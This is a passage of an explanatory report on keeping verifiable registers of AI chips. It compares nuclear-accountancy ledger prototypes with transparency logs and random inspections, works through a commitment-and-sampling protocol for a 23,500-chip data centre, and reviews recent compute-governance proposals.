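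SLAFKA has three fictional operators and three fictional regulators. When an operator ships a batch, the software marks it as in transit to a named receiver. The receiver takes ownership by recording the batch's arrival but cannot change the stated contents in that step, so if it measures a different amount, it must enter a separate remeasurement. A regulator who has checked a batch marks it as verified, and any later transaction removes the mark. A chip register should also remove the mark after any later transaction, because a check is weak evidence about a chip that has since moved.

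Regulators could see changes as operators enter them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report. But operators currently use this delay to find and correct mistakes. If every entry is visible immediately, somebody has to decide when it becomes an official declaration. The report suggests that a company could keep a private ledger for daily movements and copy the reconciled figures to a shared one.

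The prototype handled the required transactions and produced a standard material balance report, but the team did not design it to be secure. Only the participant proposing a transaction confirms that it is valid, so a participant could in theory add an invalid one. The prototype also handles exports awkwardly because all its fictional operators are in one country. An exported batch stays on the ledger in the national regulator's name, with a foreign country code as its location. The Stimson Center also accepts that "bad data" is still bad on a blockchain and that inspectors would still have to visit plants.

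### Numbered cylinders

A prototype from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tracks numbered steel cylinders, which are much more like chips. The cylinders carry uranium between conversion, enrichment and fuel plants as uranium hexafluoride (UF6). About 100,000 are in use, and a missing one can go unnoticed for weeks. Pattengale and Farley (2019), in *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum*, simulated 75,000 shipments and receipts among 11 plants, about six months of the world's traffic, and their ledger handled this volume easily.

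They assumed that every cylinder has a unique, readable identifier, and giving chips one is among the harder problems. Their published code lets users enter any name as the reporting company and accepts a receipt for a cylinder that nobody has shipped. These shortcuts are understandable in a prototype, but they show that a ledger performs only the checks its programmers wrote.

### A protocol for 23,500 chips

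The following untested protocol illustrates how these ideas could be combined for the data centre in the earlier examples, which should hold 23,500 chips. It assumes a public log in which only an entry's owner and an inspectorate can read that entry.

1. The manufacturer enters each finished chip with its identifier, model and public key.
2. When a chip changes hands, the seller signs the shipment and the buyer signs the receipt. The seller remains responsible for the chip until the buyer signs.
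3. At the stocktaking, the site counts its chips, closes its balance and reports any that are unaccounted for. It then writes a list of the chips present, with one line for each chip's identifier, server and rack.
4. The site hashes each line with its own salt and joins the hashes into a Merkle tree. It signs the top hash, the date and the number of lines, and sends them to the log as its commitment.
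5. Once a tree head covers the commitment, inspectors arrive unannounced. They draw line numbers at random only when they are inside the building.
6. For each number, the site reveals the line, its salt and the hashes that connect it to the top hash. The inspector checks them, goes to the rack and asks the chip for a signature.
7. The inspectorate logs the result, including which lines it drew and how many chips passed.

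If 500 chips on the list are missing, 141 checks give the inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The proof for each line needs at most 15 hashes, because the list is too long for a 14-level hash tree, which holds 16,384 lines, but fits in a 15-level tree, which holds 32,768. At 32 bytes per hash, the proofs for all 141 lines total less than 68 kilobytes. Walking to 141 racks will take far longer than checking the hashes.

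Some chips may leave the site between the stocktaking and the inspection. The site has to log each shipment before the chip leaves, so that it cannot explain a missing chip by inventing a shipment after the inspectors arrive.

Neither the inspectors nor the site should choose which lines are checked. If the inspectors choose, the site may suspect them of picking the racks that a spy would want to see. If anyone learns the selection early, the site has time to prepare. A public random number generator avoids both problems if the inspectors use a number it publishes after they arrive.

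If the line numbers were calculated from the site's own top hash, the site could cheat before submitting the hash. With 500 chips missing, a sample of 141 misses all of them about one time in 20. The site could keep changing its salts, and therefore its top hash, until the calculation selected only chips that were present. That would take about 20 attempts, which a computer could make in less than a second.

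### Why the site has to commit first

Suppose the site has sold 500 chips and has not committed to its list, which the inspectors have never read. When the inspectors ask to see line 4,812, the site can fill in that line with any chip still in the building. If it does this 141 times, it is certain to pass the inspection. If the site had committed to the list before the draw, it could reveal only what line 4,812 already contained, even if that was a chip it had sold.

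The site could still prepare a dishonest list in advance, replacing the lines for the 500 missing chips with second copies of lines for chips it still has. Every line would then correspond to a genuine chip with a valid signature, and the salted hashes would not reveal the copies. Inspectors would notice only if they drew both copies of the same line, and the chance of that in 141 draws is less than 2%.

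A program should therefore read the whole list, recalculate the top hash and confirm that all 23,500 identifiers are different. If the site's operator considers the list too sensitive to hand over, the inspectors can run the program on a computer that stays in the building. The program can also compare the list with the logged transfers. In this example, it would find 500 chips that the site had received but neither shipped nor listed.

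Another solution would be for a register to assign each chip a fixed position in every site's tree, just as the map in Philippe and colleagues' escrow has exactly one entry for each place. The site would commit to "here" or "not here" at each position, so it could not list a chip twice. With 7 million chips, each proof would need 23 hashes instead of 15. If police found a chip in a warehouse, they could also ask a suspected owner to prove whether it had declared that chip.

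### Five test cases

The table compares nuclear-style accountancy, a log without inspections and the combined protocol. It assumes that readers of the log save and compare tree heads.

| Test case | Accountancy with inspection | Log alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deleted entry:** the registrar removes a shipment | Detectable if another party kept a copy | Detectable by anyone with a tree head that covered it | Detectable from tree heads; the buyer's or seller's copy shows what is gone |
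| **Split view:** two governments receive different records | Detectable if they compare reports, which may be confidential | Detectable when they compare tree heads | Detectable when they compare tree heads |
| **False entry:** a site lists 500 chips it has sold | 95% chance with 141 checks, if the site cannot change its list after the draw | Not detectable | 95% chance, and outsiders can confirm that the list came before the draw |
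| **Borrowed chips:** a site fills gaps with a sister site's chips | Detectable if inspectors test keys and compare both sites' lists | Not detectable if the site lists the missing chips' identifiers | Detectable by the same tests, and neither site can revise its list afterwards |
| **Undeclared chips:** a company keeps 2,000 chips off its books | Sampling cannot detect them; inspectors need outside records, a tip or a search | Detectable only if the manufacturer or a seller entered them | The manufacturer's entries show which chips to look for; chips it never entered still require a tip or a search |

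The log is most useful against a dishonest registrar, while inspections are most useful against a dishonest site. The combination works best against chip borrowing if sister sites commit to their lists on the same day. If a site then lists a borrowed chip under the chip's own identifier, that chip appears on both sites' lists.

### Would a signed database do as well?

An inspectorate could run most of this protocol with an ordinary database that nobody else would need to read. Sites would send it signed declarations, and it would return signed, timestamped receipts. A site could not deny its declaration or change it after the draw, because the inspectorate would already have the commitment. If the inspectorate lost a declaration, the site could produce the receipt.

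This is a strong objection, and Pattengale and Farley partly concede it. They write that their ledger's function is "essentially no different" from that of a standard database. They think its main value is that it stops plants from manipulating shared records and helps organisations that distrust one another keep common data. But they would also make the IAEA the ledger's central authority, partly because states regard it as a trusted third party. States that trust the IAEA in that role might also be content to let it keep an ordinary database. Pattengale and Farley do report that plants are reluctant to trust any single party to protect their shipping data. That is a reason to encrypt the data, but they point out that an ordinary database can be encrypted too.

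The database fails when the inspectorate and the site both want to change the record. Suppose the inspectors find that three of the 141 chips are missing, and the inspectorate's director wants to protect the company. The company signs a new list with last week's date, the director substitutes it for the old one, and the inspectors draw a new sample. All the signatures are valid. With a public log, other governments have tree heads that cover the original commitment, so they can expose the substitution. The director could still hide the bad result by not logging it, so inspectors should log each visit when they arrive. Others can then see when a visit has no result.

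A public log is useful when the register's users distrust whoever runs it, as rival states do. China would have little reason to accept an American database as proof of how many chips American companies hold, and the United States would have little reason to accept a Chinese one. With a log, each could save the other's tree heads and use them to check whether the other had later changed its records. Inspectors would still have to establish whether the records were true.

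If Singapore and Malaysia each keep a register of chips, the two registers should agree when a chip moves between the countries, but somebody has to compare them. The Stimson Center reports that STUK, the European Commission and the IAEA did not compare the nuclear balances in their databases, so errors could persist for a long time. Ordinary databases with a common format could fix that, and Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) also built a *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*. With transparency logs, neither country can quietly change its entry after the comparison reveals a mismatch.

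A public log would mostly add expense and work for a single national regulator. Under the optional register in the Chip Security Act, for example, the Commerce Department would collect the records, use them and enforce the law, so a signed database with good backups would meet its needs. Running a log is cheap, but people have to monitor it, protect the signing keys and keep millions of salts for years. A distributed ledger would be even harder to run; Pattengale and Farley warn of a shortage of specialists and a lack of common standards.

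A cheaper compromise is for the inspectorate to keep its own database and send every member government a hash of it each day. This prevents the inspectorate from rewriting old records unnoticed, but a government can check a plain hash only by reading the whole database. Using the root of a Merkle tree as the daily hash turns the database into a transparency log without public readers. Each government can then check its own entries and confirm that the inspectorate has only added records, without changing or deleting old ones.

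When the records and the chips disagree, people have to decide what should happen, because none of these systems can settle it. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of agreements that computer code would carry out, concludes that automated enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party has to arbitrate. The same applies to a chip register. A log can prove that a company declared 23,500 chips, and an inspector can report that three are missing from a sample, but somebody has to decide whether the cause is theft or an unrecorded repair.

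### What recent chip proposals choose

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "tamper-resistant, centralized database" of each chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use, starting at the factory. Certified third parties would audit large data centres and review their usage records, access records and physical security, which could reveal false entries. But whoever controls a central database can usually change it, so a register shared by rival states would also need outside copies or hashes of its records.

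*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts more emphasis on inspection. It concerns chips with a secure processor that can enforce rules about their use. The proposed registry would cover these chips, other chips that could be useful for AI, data centres, chip factories and the factories' equipment, and inspectors would inspect a random selection of each. They would check that registered owners still have their chips, and look for unregistered clusters in data centres and unregistered production in factories. This deals with undeclared chips better than sampling a list of declared ones does. The secure chips could also log when they were switched off, and their owners would have to explain those periods.

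In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Their six "layers" of verification range from security features in chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence, and each would ideally be able to expose a violation on its own. They also worry that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Public logs address a similar concern by sharing records.

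In his 2026 review, Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy and expects that engineers could build one in the near term without fundamental research. He mentions a proposal to record chips' serial numbers on a blockchain. He also finds that existing rules in the European Union and the United States, like the voluntary arrangements in Britain, have relied on companies' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical way to check them. A blockchain of serial numbers would preserve such figures but would not make them more accurate.
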